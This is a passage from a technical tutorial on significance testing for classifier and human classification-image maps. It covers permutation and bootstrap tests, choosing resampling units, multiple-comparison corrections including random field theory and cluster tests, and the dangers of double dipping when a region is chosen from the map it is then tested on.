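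Each participant saw each photograph only once, so shuffling within photographs was impossible. It was also unnecessary, because the masks did not depend on the photograph. Wiesmann and colleagues write that they permuted the answers "with replacement", which may mean that they drew each answer afresh from the observed ones. The number of correct answers would then vary a little between shuffles, but this hardly matters with nearly 800 trials.

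Their threshold for a single element was a z-score of 3.2, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.0007. Counting how many of 1,000 shuffles match or exceed the observed value cannot give a p-value that small, since the minimum is 1/1,001. Converting to z-scores avoids this limit but assumes that the null distribution is normal far into its tail. That assumption is reasonable for a sum over hundreds of trials, but less so for a rare output or for a summary such as the map's largest value.

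### Redrawing the noise at one pixel

Shuffling doesn't correct for correlated noise, because it moves each perturbation as a whole and so preserves the correlations between pixels. In the earlier example, the classifier used one pixel, and the noise in an unused neighbour had a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in that pixel. The neighbour had a map value of 0.40, and a permutation test also finds it highly significant.

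A conditional randomisation test keeps the outputs and the used pixel fixed and redraws the neighbour's noise from its distribution given the used pixel. That distribution is normal, with a mean of half the used pixel's value and a variance of 0.75. The redrawn noise has the same correlation with the used pixel as the original, so its map value also averages 0.40. The observed value falls in the middle of the redrawn ones, so the result is not significant. Redrawing the used pixel's noise instead gives an average of 0.20, which is 22 standard deviations below the observed 0.80 after 1,000 queries. Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix gave the same z-score, but the conditional randomisation test remains valid when the classifier is not linear.

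Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, uses this test to obtain p-values for single features from TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Salem notes that Shapley values, a popular measure of how much each feature contributes to an output, do not provide a significance test or separate a feature's own relevance from what it shares with other features. The researcher has to estimate how the features depend on one another in ordinary data, but knows this dependence exactly when the inputs are designed noise.

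### The bootstrap

A permutation test checks whether chance alone could plausibly produce a map value. Because shuffling destroys the effect, the test can't estimate how precise that value is. The bootstrap estimates this precision by resampling the data in pairs, keeping each output with its own perturbation.

1. Draw $N$ queries at random from the $N$ real ones, with replacement, so that some queries appear several times and about 37% not at all.
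2. Recompute the map value, or the average over the region, from the resampled queries.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

The bootstrap values centre on the observed value, while the shuffled values centre on zero. For a patch pixel with an observed value of 0.20 after 1,000 queries, the interval is about 0.14 to 0.26. For the average over the whole patch, it is about 0.19 to 0.21. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a value of 0.20 means that brightening the pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation on every query would raise the share of $+1$ outputs by about one percentage point.

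Percentile intervals work well for averages but badly for summaries that noise always increases, such as the norm of a map. A pure-noise map from 1,000 queries has a norm of about 0.89. Resampling adds more noise, so the bootstrap norms are about 1.25, and the interval would lie entirely above the value it is meant to describe.

### Queries, images, speakers and training runs

The researcher must also decide what to resample. The units can be queries, images, people or training runs, and each choice supports a claim about a different population.

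| Unit resampled | What stays fixed | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The trained classifier and the base images | Other perturbations of the same images, given to the same classifier |
| Images | The trained classifier | Other images of the same kind |
| Speakers or patients | The training method | Other people from the same population |
| Training runs | The architecture and the training data | Other classifiers from the same training procedure |

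The bootstrap resamples whole units, each with all its queries. If the units are speakers, for example, a speaker drawn twice contributes all her queries twice.

The conclusion can depend on whether queries or speakers are resampled. Suppose a researcher trains one classifier for each of 22 speakers and gives each classifier 10,000 queries. At one element of the map, the true value varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average over the 22 is 0.01. Resampling queries gives a standard error of 0.002 and a z-score of 4.7, so the average for these 22 classifiers is very unlikely to be zero. Resampling speakers gives a standard error of 0.021 and a z-score of about 0.5, so there is no evidence that the average differs from zero among speakers in general. More queries would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 22 speakers.

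Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow when there are few units. A percentile interval for an average over 22 speakers is about 8% narrower than the standard interval based on the t-distribution, and one for an average over five training runs is nearly 40% narrower. With only five runs, the t-based interval is the better choice.

An average can also hide strong effects that differ in sign between people. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* recommends testing each participant separately and then estimating how common the effect is in the population. The participants can also be deep neural networks. If 11 of 22 speakers show an effect that is significant at the 5% level, and the test always detects a real effect, the estimated share of the population with the effect is 47%. It is below 50% because some of the 11 may be false positives. The 95% interval runs from about 24%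 to 70%.

### The sleep-deprivation study

The voice study by Thoret and colleagues has several of these units. Each of the 22 women read aloud in six sessions, three on the day before the short nights and three on the day after. The researchers cut the recordings into 15-second frames and described each frame with 22,528 numbers giving the energy at different frequencies and rates of modulation. They compressed these to 30 components before training a support vector machine classifier for each woman. They split each woman's frames at random 50 times, each time holding out a quarter for testing.

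The maps come from adding noise in the compressed space, with 100 probes per available frame, or 9,800 to 20,000 per classifier. Each map is the mean for the sleep-deprived class minus the mean for the rested class. For the classifiers trained on all the women together, the averaged map has low values because the 50 maps disagree.

The results of the accuracy tests for the whole group depend heavily on whether the unit of analysis is a random split or a woman. Over 50 random splits, the average accuracy was 77%, and a t-test against chance gave $t=145$. When the researchers instead tested each classifier on a woman whose recordings were not in its training set, the average was 56%, with $t=3.0$ over the 22 women and a 95% interval of about 52% to 60%. The 77% does not apply to new speakers because the random splits put frames from the same women into both the training and the test set. The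 $t$ of 145 is even less informative because each additional split reuses the same recordings, so 500 splits would have raised it to about 460 without adding any speakers.

The 50 maps for one woman have a high average correlation, 0.91, but any two of their training sets share about three quarters of their frames. The correlation shows that the map depends little on which frames the researchers held out, but recordings from another week could still give a different map.

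The natural unit to permute is the session, and each woman has only six. There are 20 ways to label three of six sessions as sleep-deprived, so no permutation test on a single woman's sessions can give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Thoret and colleagues avoided this limit by combining the women. They trained classifiers to tell two sessions apart, and accuracy was higher when one session came from before the sleep loss and the other from after it than when both came from before or both from after. Over the 22 women, the difference had a p-value of 0.00005. This is good evidence that the classifiers detected more than the variation between sessions on the same day. However, the before-and-after pairs came from two different days and the other pairs from a single day, so part of the difference could be due to the day.

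The researchers also treated each woman as one data point when they compared the maps with how sleepy the women said they felt. They reduced the 22 maps to two main dimensions, and the one that reflects the rhythm of speech had a correlation of −0.44 with reported sleepiness (p = 0.03). The standard 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.73 to −0.02, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent.

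### Repeating the map

A direct way to check a map is to make it again with new queries and correlate the two versions. In the 784-pixel example, the expected correlation between two maps is 0.07 with 100 queries each, 0.44 with 1,000 and 0.89 with 10,000. Correlations between maps of pure noise scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.036. Because the test-retest correlation depends on the number of queries as well as on the classifier, researchers should report the number of queries alongside it. The square root of the test-retest correlation estimates the correlation between one map and the map that unlimited queries would give. For a test-retest correlation of 0.44, this estimate is 0.67.

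Canas-Bajo and Whitney (2022), in *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, applied the check to people. Mooney faces are pure black-and-white pictures that most people recognise as faces when upright but not when upside down. In the usual two-choice task, participants picked the more face-like of two noisy versions of a face. They completed 2,000 trials on each of two days, 250 for each of eight base images. The researchers then correlated each person's maps from the two days.

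They compared these correlations with a baseline from shuffled responses rather than with zero, because their maps included the base face, which makes any two maps of the same face alike. They shuffled each person's responses separately for each base image, made 1,000 maps from the shuffled responses, and correlated these with the real map from the other day. In the first experiment, with six people, the average correlation was 0.26 for upright faces, which was significant, and 0.18 for inverted faces, which was not. Within the black areas of the upright faces, where the base image contains no features, a correlation of only 0.04 was significant, so the size of a test-retest correlation means little without the right baseline.

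Canas-Bajo and Whitney also report a t-value of 91 for the difference between upright and inverted faces in that experiment. With six people and four faces, a value that large would require the difference to be almost identical in every case. The test probably counted resampled maps as independent observations, which would inflate $t$ much as the 50 splits did in the voice study.

For a classifier, the researcher can repeat the map with new noise, with new images or after retraining. The same choice of units applies, and a high correlation after new noise says nothing about retraining. (Whether the map depends on training at all is a separate matter, which calls for networks with random weights or shuffled labels.)

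### Significance is cheap for a machine

Participants in the scene study took about 90 minutes to complete 800 trials. At that rate, ten million trials would take one person more than two years without a break. A classifier that processes 1,000 images a second can complete them in under three hours.

Suppose one of the irrelevant pixels in the running example has a weight of 0.01 instead of zero, a hundredth of a patch pixel's weight. The length of the weight vector remains almost exactly 4, so after ten million queries the pixel's expected z-score is

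$$0.80\times\frac{0.01}{4}\times\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 6.3,$$

the same as for a patch pixel after 1,000 queries. The p-values are equally small, but the effects are very different. Setting the noise at a patch pixel to zero would change the output on about 8% of queries. Doing so at the weak pixel would change it on about 1 in 1,250. Since few input pixels have exactly no effect on a neural network, nearly all of them would be significant with enough queries.

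After ten million queries, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.199 to 0.200 for a patch pixel and from about 0.001 to 0.003 for the weak pixel. A p-value for a map should therefore always be reported with the effect size, its interval, the unit resampled to compute that interval, and the number of queries.

A researcher can also use an interval to show that a pixel hardly matters, which is not possible with a non-significant p-value. This requires choosing a threshold below which an effect is negligible, such as a map value of 0.02, a tenth of a patch pixel's value. After 1,000 queries, the interval for an irrelevant pixel extends about 0.06 to either side of its observed value, which is too wide to rule out an effect of 0.02. After ten million, the weak pixel's whole interval lies far below 0.02, so the researcher can call the pixel both significant and negligible.

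## Correcting for thousands of pixels

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About 8 voxels should pass that threshold by chance, and smoothing the data tends to make false positives cluster, so 16 is not surprising. Once the researchers corrected for the number of voxels, none were significant, even when they relaxed the error rate from 5% to 25%.

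Many researchers at the time skipped the correction. In a journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of brain-imaging studies published in five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 studies had. It is just as easy to make this mistake with a neural network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. Some measures of the model's internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05, although the model had learned nothing. The researchers left out the correction on purpose and did not expect these correlations to survive one.

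In the 784-pixel example, about 38 irrelevant pixels pass an uncorrected 5% test. A threshold of 0.001 reduces the average to 0.8, but the chance of at least one false positive in the map is still 54%.

### Two ways to count false positives

Suppose a test marks $R$ pixels as significant and $V$ of them are false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability that $V$ is at least 1. If a researcher keeps it at 5%, 95% of maps contain no false positives. The false discovery rate is the expected value of $V/R$, counted as zero when $R$ is zero. Keeping this rate at 5% allows some false positives in a map with many true positives, as long as they make up no more than 5% of the significant pixels on average. If no pixel matters, every significant pixel is a false positive, and the two rates are equal.

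The number of significant pixels can indicate that most of them are false positives. In a brain-imaging example from *Estimating thresholding levels for random fields via Euler characteristics* (2017), 1,273 of 24,759 voxels passed the uncorrected test. That is about 5%, roughly what chance would produce, so most of the 1,273 are probably false positives. But the largest test statistic in the same data was 6.08, which may well reflect a real effect. To find out, the researcher needs to know how large the largest of 24,759 noise values tends to be.

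### Bonferroni

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 784 pixels, a pixel is significant only if p ≤ 0.05/784, or about 0.000064, which in a one-sided test means a z-score of at least 3.83. For a 256-by-256 image, with 65,536 pixels, the threshold is 4.81. The probability of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the pixels are independent, because it cannot exceed the sum of the pixels' separate false-positive probabilities.

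The number of tests should include the pixels in every map the researcher examines. A digit classifier with one map for each of ten digits has 7,840 pixels to test, which raises the threshold to 4.36.

In the running example, a patch pixel has an expected z-score of 6.3 after 1,000 queries and passes the corrected test more than 99% of the time. After 100 queries, the uncorrected test finds about 10 of the 16 patch pixels, while Bonferroni finds half a pixel on average. A patch pixel needs about 370 queries for an even chance of passing the corrected threshold of 3.83. In an image with 84 times as many pixels, the threshold rises to 4.81, but a patch pixel needs only about 580 queries for the same chance. With a fast classifier, the researcher can simply run more queries. Human observers are much slower, so a correction that needs fewer queries is worth having.

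Bonferroni is too strict when the map is smooth. Suppose the 784 pixels formed 49 blocks of 16, and the pixels in each block always had the same value. The map would then contain only 49 separate tests, for which the right threshold is 3.08. Using the Bonferroni threshold for 784 tests, 3.83, would reduce the family-wise error rate from 5% to 0.3%, and the researcher would needlessly miss real features. Real maps are less extreme, but smoothing also makes neighbouring pixels similar. Bennett and colleagues say this is why Bonferroni may be too conservative for most brain-imaging data.

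### The permutation test on the largest value

A permutation test can account for the similarity between neighbouring pixels without modelling it. The researcher compares each pixel with the largest value anywhere in each shuffled map, rather than with that pixel's own shuffled values.

1. Convert the real map to z-scores, using each pixel's own null standard deviation.
2. Shuffle the outputs as in the basic permutation test, and recompute the whole map in the same way, including any smoothing.
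3. Record the largest z-score in this map.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 recorded values.
5. For each pixel in the real map, count how many recorded values are at least as large as its z-score. If the count is $k$, the corrected p-value is $(1+k)/1{,}000$.

A pixel is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 50 of the 999 recorded values reach its z-score. The researcher has to apply the same shuffle to every pixel, because shuffling pixels separately would destroy the correlations between them. For a two-sided test, the recorded value is the largest absolute z-score, and when there are several maps it is the largest across all of them.

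A map contains a false positive only if the largest value among its irrelevant pixels passes the threshold, so the value to record from each shuffled map is the largest. The test remains valid when some pixels are relevant. The largest value over all pixels in a shuffled map is at least as large as the largest over the irrelevant ones, so including the relevant pixels can raise the threshold but never lower it.

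Testing the largest value also takes few shuffles. The smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can give is $1/(B+1)$, so a researcher who applies Bonferroni to ordinary permutation p-values needs at least 15,679 shuffles before any of 784 pixels can be significant. With 65,536 pixels, the minimum is over 1.3 million. The test on the largest value works with 999 shuffles for an image of any size, because it makes only one comparison for the whole map. If the pixels are independent, its threshold is about 3.82, almost the same as Bonferroni's, with a standard error of about 0.035 from using only 999 shuffles. If the map is smooth, the threshold is lower.

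Converting to z-scores matters when the noise level varies across the map. In the earlier bubbles example, the null standard deviation of $B_j$ was twice as large in the corners as in the middle. If the researcher recorded the largest raw value, it would usually come from near the corners, and a feature in the middle would need a much higher z-score to pass.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

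In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the usual method for controlling the false discovery rate. The researcher chooses a rate $q$, such as 5%, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher then finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $kq/m$ and declares the pixels with the $k$ smallest p-values significant.

Here is the procedure for ten pixels with $q=0.05$.

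| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.050 |

The largest rank with a p-value within its limit is 5, so five pixels are significant. They include the pixel at rank 3, even though its p-value is slightly over the limit for that rank. Two pixels would be significant under Bonferroni, which sets a limit of 0.005 for every pixel, and six would be significant without correction.

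The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is higher when many pixels have small p-values, because its limit increases with rank, so more pixels pass. In the running example after 300 queries, Bonferroni finds five or six of the 16 patch pixels on average. Benjamini-Hochberg finds nine or ten, but also produces about one false positive in every two maps.

After 1,000 queries, Benjamini-Hochberg finds nearly all 16 patch pixels, but more than half of the maps also contain at least one irrelevant pixel. This is consistent with a 5% false discovery rate, since one false positive among 17 significant pixels is a small proportion. But the rate applies only to the whole set of significant pixels. If a researcher found the patch unsurprising and instead interpreted an isolated significant pixel in a corner, the interpretation would always be wrong in this example, because every significant pixel outside the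 patch is a false positive. After a false discovery rate correction, researchers should not single out individual pixels for interpretation.

The procedure is valid for independent pixels, and for one-sided tests on Gaussian maps in which no two pixels are negatively correlated. White noise smoothed with a Gaussian kernel meets this condition. A map multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix to remove the blur from correlated noise often does not, because the multiplication can make the sampling errors of neighbouring pixels negatively correlated. A version that is valid under any dependence divides all the limits by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$. For 784 pixels this sum is about 7.2, so much of the gain in power is lost.

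Another problem is that smoothing spreads a strong feature over neighbouring pixels, which then count as true discoveries and raise the limits for the rest of the map. One answer is to count features instead of pixels. *Multiple Testing of Local Maxima for Detection of Peaks in Random Fields* (2014) applies multiple testing to the local peaks of a map, so that a broad feature with a single peak counts once.

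### Random field theory

Before computers could run thousands of shuffles quickly, brain-imaging researchers used a formula to derive thresholds for smooth maps. Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues (2005) applied this method to classification images in *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images*. The formula comes from the theory of random fields, which assign a random value to every point in a space. After smoothing, a pure-noise map is approximately a Gaussian random field sampled at the pixels.

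The formula uses a measure of smoothness, usually the full width at half maximum, $F$, which is the width of the smoothing kernel at half its peak height. For a Gaussian kernel, $F$ is about 2.35 standard deviations. A square with sides of length $F$ is called a resolution element, or resel. A 28-by-28 map smoothed to $F=5$ pixels has $784/25$, or about 31, resels.

Applying Bonferroni to the resels as if they were 31 independent tests would give a threshold of 2.95, which is far too low. A smooth map can peak anywhere within a resel, so it has more chances to reach a high value than it would with one test per resel.

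Random field theory counts these chances using the excursion set, the part of the map with z-scores at or above a threshold $u$. In two dimensions, the Euler characteristic of this set is the number of separate blobs minus the number of holes in them. At a low threshold, the blobs are large and full of holes, but as the threshold rises, the holes close up and most of the blobs vanish. *Random fields of multivariate test statistics, with applications to shape analysis* (2008) uses this to explain why the Euler characteristic helps with testing. At a very high threshold, a noise map usually has no blobs and occasionally has one, so the Euler characteristic is nearly always 0 or 1. Its expected value is then close to the probability that the map's largest value reaches $u$, which is the family-wise error rate when no pixel matters.

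The expected value has an explicit formula. For a map with sides $a$ and $b$, the version in Chamandy, Worsley and colleagues (2008), *Tilted Euler characteristic densities for Central Limit random fields*, becomes

$$P(\max z \ge u)\approx Q(u)+\frac{a+b}{F}\,\frac{\sqrt{4\ln 2}}{2\pi}\,e^{-u^2/2}+\frac{ab}{F^2}\,\frac{4\ln 2}{(2\pi)^{3/2}}\,u\,e^{-u^2/2},$$

where $Q(u)$ is the probability that a single standard normal variable exceeds $u$. The last term depends on the map's area in resels. The middle term depends on half its perimeter and allows for blobs that the edge of the map cuts off.

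For the 28-by-28 map with $F=5$, $(a+b)/F$ is 11.2 and $ab/F^2$ is 31.4. At $u=3.49$, the terms are 0.0002, 0.0067 and 0.0436, which add up to just over 0.05. The threshold is therefore about 3.5, compared with 3.83 for Bonferroni. An unsmoothed map with about 210 independent pixels would need the same threshold.

The difference grows with the size and smoothness of the image. For a 256-by-256 map smoothed to $F=20$ pixels, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.95, compared with 4.81 for Bonferroni. Since z-scores grow with the square root of the number of queries, a feature that just reaches 3.95 would need about 50% more queries to reach 4.81.

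The larger gain in power comes from the smoothing itself. Suppose the patch in the running example is a 4-by-4 square. After 100 queries, smoothing to $F=5$ averages the signal over the patch and raises the expected z-score near its centre from 2.0 to about 6.2, so the random field test detects the patch almost every time. But a significant pixel in a smoothed map shows only that the output is associated with a weighted average of the noise around that pixel. After 1,000 queries, pixels up to three places outside the patch tend to pass the test too.

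### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the map is smooth relative to the pixel spacing. Taylor, Worsley and Gosselin (2007), in *Maxima of discretely sampled random fields, with an application to 'bubbles'*, distinguish this case from a rough map, where adjacent pixels are nearly independent. A continuous field can peak between pixels, and the formula counts those peaks even though the researcher never sees them. With $F=1$, the formula's threshold for the 28-by-28 map would be 4.34, stricter than Bonferroni's. The formula gives a lower threshold than Bonferroni's only when $F$ is above about 2.7 pixels. Neither threshold depends on the outputs, so the researcher can compute both and use the lower one.

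Taylor and colleagues also developed a method for maps of intermediate smoothness. According to *Peak Inference for Gaussian Random Fields on a Lattice* (2025), it is valid only for maps that come from smoothing white noise with a separable kernel, meaning one that works along the rows and columns independently. A Gaussian kernel aligned with the pixel grid is separable.

Smoothness and variance should also be the same everywhere. *Random field theory-based p-values* (2018) calls this property stationarity and describes it as a fundamental assumption of the theory. Clipping violates this assumption because it reduces the variance of the noise more in the dark parts of an image than in the grey parts. Dividing each pixel's value by its null standard deviation makes the variance equal again, but not necessarily the smoothness.

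The remaining assumption is that the noise map is Gaussian, which can be false with bubbles even after thousands of trials. At each pixel, most mask values are close to zero and a few are large, so their sum over trials has a skewed distribution unless there are enough bubbles. Chamandy and colleagues derived a correction for this and applied it to an experiment in which each of ten people judged about 3,000 partly hidden faces as happy or fearful. The images had 65,536 pixels, and the researchers adjusted the number of bubbles to keep accuracy near 75%. For typical values from such an experiment, the corrected threshold is 3.97, compared with about 4.13 from the Gaussian formula and 4.81 from Bonferroni.

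In that case the Gaussian formula is merely too strict. But when the outcome that counts as positive is in the minority, for instance when a classifier gets fewer than half of the masked images right, the Gaussian threshold is too low and the family-wise error rate exceeds 5%. Classifier outputs are often unbalanced, so the permutation test on the largest value, which reproduces the skew automatically, is safer for a bubbles map.

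### Testing clusters

A faint but broad feature may have no pixel above the corrected threshold, yet cover a larger area than noise is likely to produce. A cluster test can detect such a feature. The researcher chooses a cluster-forming threshold, such as 2.7, and groups adjacent pixels above it into clusters. The test statistic is cluster size, and a cluster's p-value is the probability that a noise map contains one at least as large.

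Random field theory can approximate how large a cluster must be to be significant. In the smoothed 28-by-28 map, about 2.7 pixels should exceed a threshold of 2.7 by chance. The expected number of clusters, approximated by the expected Euler characteristic, is about 0.47, so noise clusters average 5.8 pixels. In two dimensions, cluster sizes above a high threshold roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the expected number of clusters with at least $s$ pixels is about $0.47\,e^{-s/5.8}$. This falls to 0.05 at about 13 pixels, so a cluster at least that large is significant. With a cluster-forming threshold of 2.3, noise clusters are larger and more frequent, and the minimum size rises to about 24 pixels.

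The right minimum cluster size depends on the map. Bennett and colleagues criticise researchers who use one rule, such as p < 0.001 and more than eight adjacent voxels, for every dataset. By the same approximation, that rule would give a false positive in about 2% of noise maps of 28 by 28 pixels with $F=5$, but in about 70% of noise maps with the size and smoothness of Chamandy and colleagues' images.

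The permutation version needs no formula for cluster sizes. For each shuffle, the researcher recomputes and smooths the map, applies the cluster-forming threshold, and records the size of the largest cluster. The corrected p-value of a cluster in the real map is again $(1+k)/(B+1)$, where $k$ is the number of shuffles whose largest cluster is at least as big as that cluster. *Pixel-Wise Modelling and non-parametric statistics*, a software guide, describes a permutation test and a bootstrap test of this kind for two-dimensional maps.

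A significant cluster does not support a claim about any single pixel in it. Rejecting the hypothesis that the whole cluster is noise does not show which of its pixels affect the output, or how many do. After 1,000 queries in the running example, the cluster around the 16-pixel patch would contain about 76 pixels at a threshold of 2.7, and nearly four-fifths of them would have no effect on the output. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the classifier uses the cluster's outline, or a pixel at its edge that falls on an eye. The cluster's size also depends on the smoothing and the number of queries, so it does not measure the size of the feature.

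### False positives in brain imaging

Cluster tests based on random field theory were standard in brain imaging for years before researchers checked them thoroughly on real scans. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) analysed scans of people at rest as if they had been performing a task, so any task effect they found had to be a false positive. The cluster tests had a false positive rate well above the nominal 5%. Tests on single voxels were conservative, and permutation tests generally came close to the intended rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this result among the discoveries that forced neuroscientists to re-examine their statistics.

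Part of the explanation was that the theory assumed the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. In real scans the correlation persisted over longer distances, which makes large noise clusters more common. A low cluster-forming threshold made the problem worse, because the approximation for cluster size is accurate only at high thresholds.

Researchers who probe classifiers have an advantage because they design the noise. If they use white noise and smooth the map with a Gaussian kernel, the correlations have the assumed shape. But noise that imitates natural images is correlated over long distances, much like the brain scans, and clipping and bubbles can make smoothness uneven. A permutation test is therefore the better default for clusters. Uneven smoothness affects only its sensitivity. Chance clusters are larger in the smooth parts of the map and set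 the minimum size for the whole map, so real features in the rough parts are harder to detect.

Theorists are also working on better formulas. *Cluster size distributions of discrete random fields* (2026) derives exact distributions for clusters on a pixel grid when the map is stationary, whether or not it is Gaussian. For non-stationary maps, it gives a distribution for clusters around a local peak.

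Researchers can check whichever test they use by replacing the classifier's outputs with random ones at the observed response rates and running the complete analysis. If they do this 1,000 times, about 5% of the runs should produce at least one significant result. The check needs no further queries to the classifier, and it also catches programming errors that a theoretical analysis of the test would miss.

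### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to say about the map.

| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The output is associated with each of the marked pixels | Permutation test on the largest value, or Bonferroni if the map is rough |
| Most of the marked pixels are associated with the output | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| The output is associated with something in this area | Permutation test on cluster size |
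| The output is associated with this one region, chosen in advance | Ordinary permutation test, with no correction |
| This area hardly matters | Confidence interval that excludes effects above a stated size |

Benjamini-Hochberg works well for listing candidates for further experiments, where a few false leads do little harm. Family-wise control is more appropriate for a published map in which readers will interpret individual spots. The entry for a region chosen in advance does not cover regions picked by eye from the finished map, which need different methods.

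A thresholded map leaves every non-significant area blank, which makes it easy to conclude wrongly that an area does not matter. In *Abnormal visual representations associated with confusion of perceived facial expression in schizophrenia*, Faghel-Soubeyrand, Lecomte and colleagues (2020) used bubbles to compare people who had both schizophrenia and social anxiety with controls. Their maps show only the regions significant at the 5% level. The controls' map includes the mouth and the eyes, while the patients' map includes only the mouth, so the researchers conclude that the patients never relied on the eyes. But the blank area shows only that the eyes did not reach the threshold in a group of 16. Showing that the patients used the eyes less than the controls did requires a test of the difference between the groups at the eyes, and showing that they hardly used them at all requires a narrow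 confidence interval around zero.

The researcher should choose the correction, the amount of smoothing and any cluster-forming threshold before looking at the results. Each method keeps its error rate at 5% when used alone, but a researcher who tries several and reports the most interesting map will have a higher error rate. If there is a good reason to try several amounts of smoothing, the permutation test on the largest value can correct for all of them. The researcher converts every version of the map to z-scores and, for each shuffle, records the largest value across all the versions.

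## Testing a region that was chosen from the map

An ordinary permutation test is valid for a region that the researcher chose in advance. But researchers often choose a bright area from the map, average the map values in it and test that average. This is circular, because the noise that helped make the area bright also raises the average.

### A significant region in pure noise

Suppose the 784-pixel map is pure noise, so that its z-scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The researcher picks the 16 highest pixels, and their z-scores average about 2.4. For 16 pixels chosen in advance, this average would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/4. A naive test therefore divides 2.4 by 1/4 and gets a z-score of about 9.6, with a p-value of about $4\times10^{-22}$, even though the map contains no real feature.

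Practically all noise maps would give a naive z-score above 8, because the score varies little between maps, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. As with false positives at single pixels, more queries would not help.

A permutation test has the same problem if the researcher keeps the 16 pixels fixed while shuffling the outputs, because the shuffled averages then centre on zero. The solution is to repeat the selection by averaging the 16 highest pixels in each shuffled map. These averages centre on 2.4, so an observed average of 2.4 is unremarkable. If the observed average is significant in this test, at least one of the 16 pixels is associated with the output. The method only works if the researcher chose the region by a rule that a computer can repeat, not by eye.

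Neuroscientists call the circular version double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as using the same data to select something and then to analyse the selection, and warn that it distorts estimates as well as tests. A simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that selecting a region on one comparison can bias another. The simulated region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Selecting locations with a large difference between A and D favours those where noise happened to raise the response to A, so A then appears to exceed B, with p < 0.01. Selecting the region from independent data removes this false difference.

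*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* also lists removing outliers and dividing the data into subgroups after seeing the results as examples of this kind of selection. A researcher who drops the base images that "didn't work" and then tests the map made from the rest has the same problem.

### Fresh queries

The simplest remedy is to fix the region and then run new queries. The new noise did not affect the choice of region, so the average over the region has an ordinary null distribution. In the pure-noise example, the new z-score centres on 0 instead of 9.6, and a 5% test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The researcher tests only one region, so does not need to correct for 784 pixels.

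A fast classifier can process another 1,000 queries in about a second. If the classifier is available and the claim is about that classifier and those base images, a more complicated method is rarely justified.

Fresh queries also correct the estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the researcher has run only 100 queries on the classifier with the 16-pixel patch. On average, the 16 highest pixels include six or seven patch pixels and nine or ten irrelevant ones. Their map values average about 0.27, but the expected value for the same pixels in new data is 0.08. Another 100 queries would give the region an expected z-score of about 3.2, so it would usually pass the test even though most of its pixels are irrelevant. Passing therefore does not confirm the region's outline, and the same is true of a significant cluster.

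The new queries can be used for only one test. If the region fails and the researcher uses the combined data to choose a better one, testing the second region requires another set of new queries.

### Selecting without bias

Using the data twice does not always invalidate a test. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the claim that it always does, and notes that Kriegeskorte and colleagues limited their warning to cases where the test statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. A researcher who picks a region, such as the loop of a 9, from the base image alone has not used the noise to choose it and can test it on the existing queries.

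The researcher can use the same map to choose a region and test it if the two steps rely on independent parts of the map. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether two classifiers' maps differ, and each map comes from 1,000 queries with separate noise. The sampling errors in the sum of the two maps are uncorrelated with those in their difference, so the researcher can choose the region where the sum is largest and test the difference there. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* develops this idea for brain recordings, where researchers can use the data to choose a region or time window without inflating the false-positive rate.

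The two maps must be equally noisy. If one came from 1,000 queries and the other from 250, the errors in their sum and difference would have a correlation of magnitude 0.6. Choosing a region with a large sum would then favour places where noise had raised the less precise map, which would bias the difference.

### Splitting the data

A claim about people in general must be tested on people whose data were not used to choose the region. Querying the classifier again does not provide new patients or speakers, and recruiting them may be expensive or impossible. Researchers usually use sample splitting instead, choosing the region from one part of the data and testing it on the rest.

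Splitting is valid but reduces power, because it leaves less data both for finding the right region and for testing it. If the researcher could get only 100 queries in the patch example, each step would have 50. The 16 highest pixels in the first half would include only about four patch pixels, and the expected z-score in the second half would be about 1.3, below the threshold of 1.645.

Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, add that splitting requires independent observations from the same distribution and cannot test a result about a single case. For example, a hospital with one scan of a patient cannot choose a region on half of the scan and test the same region on the other half.

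### Selective inference

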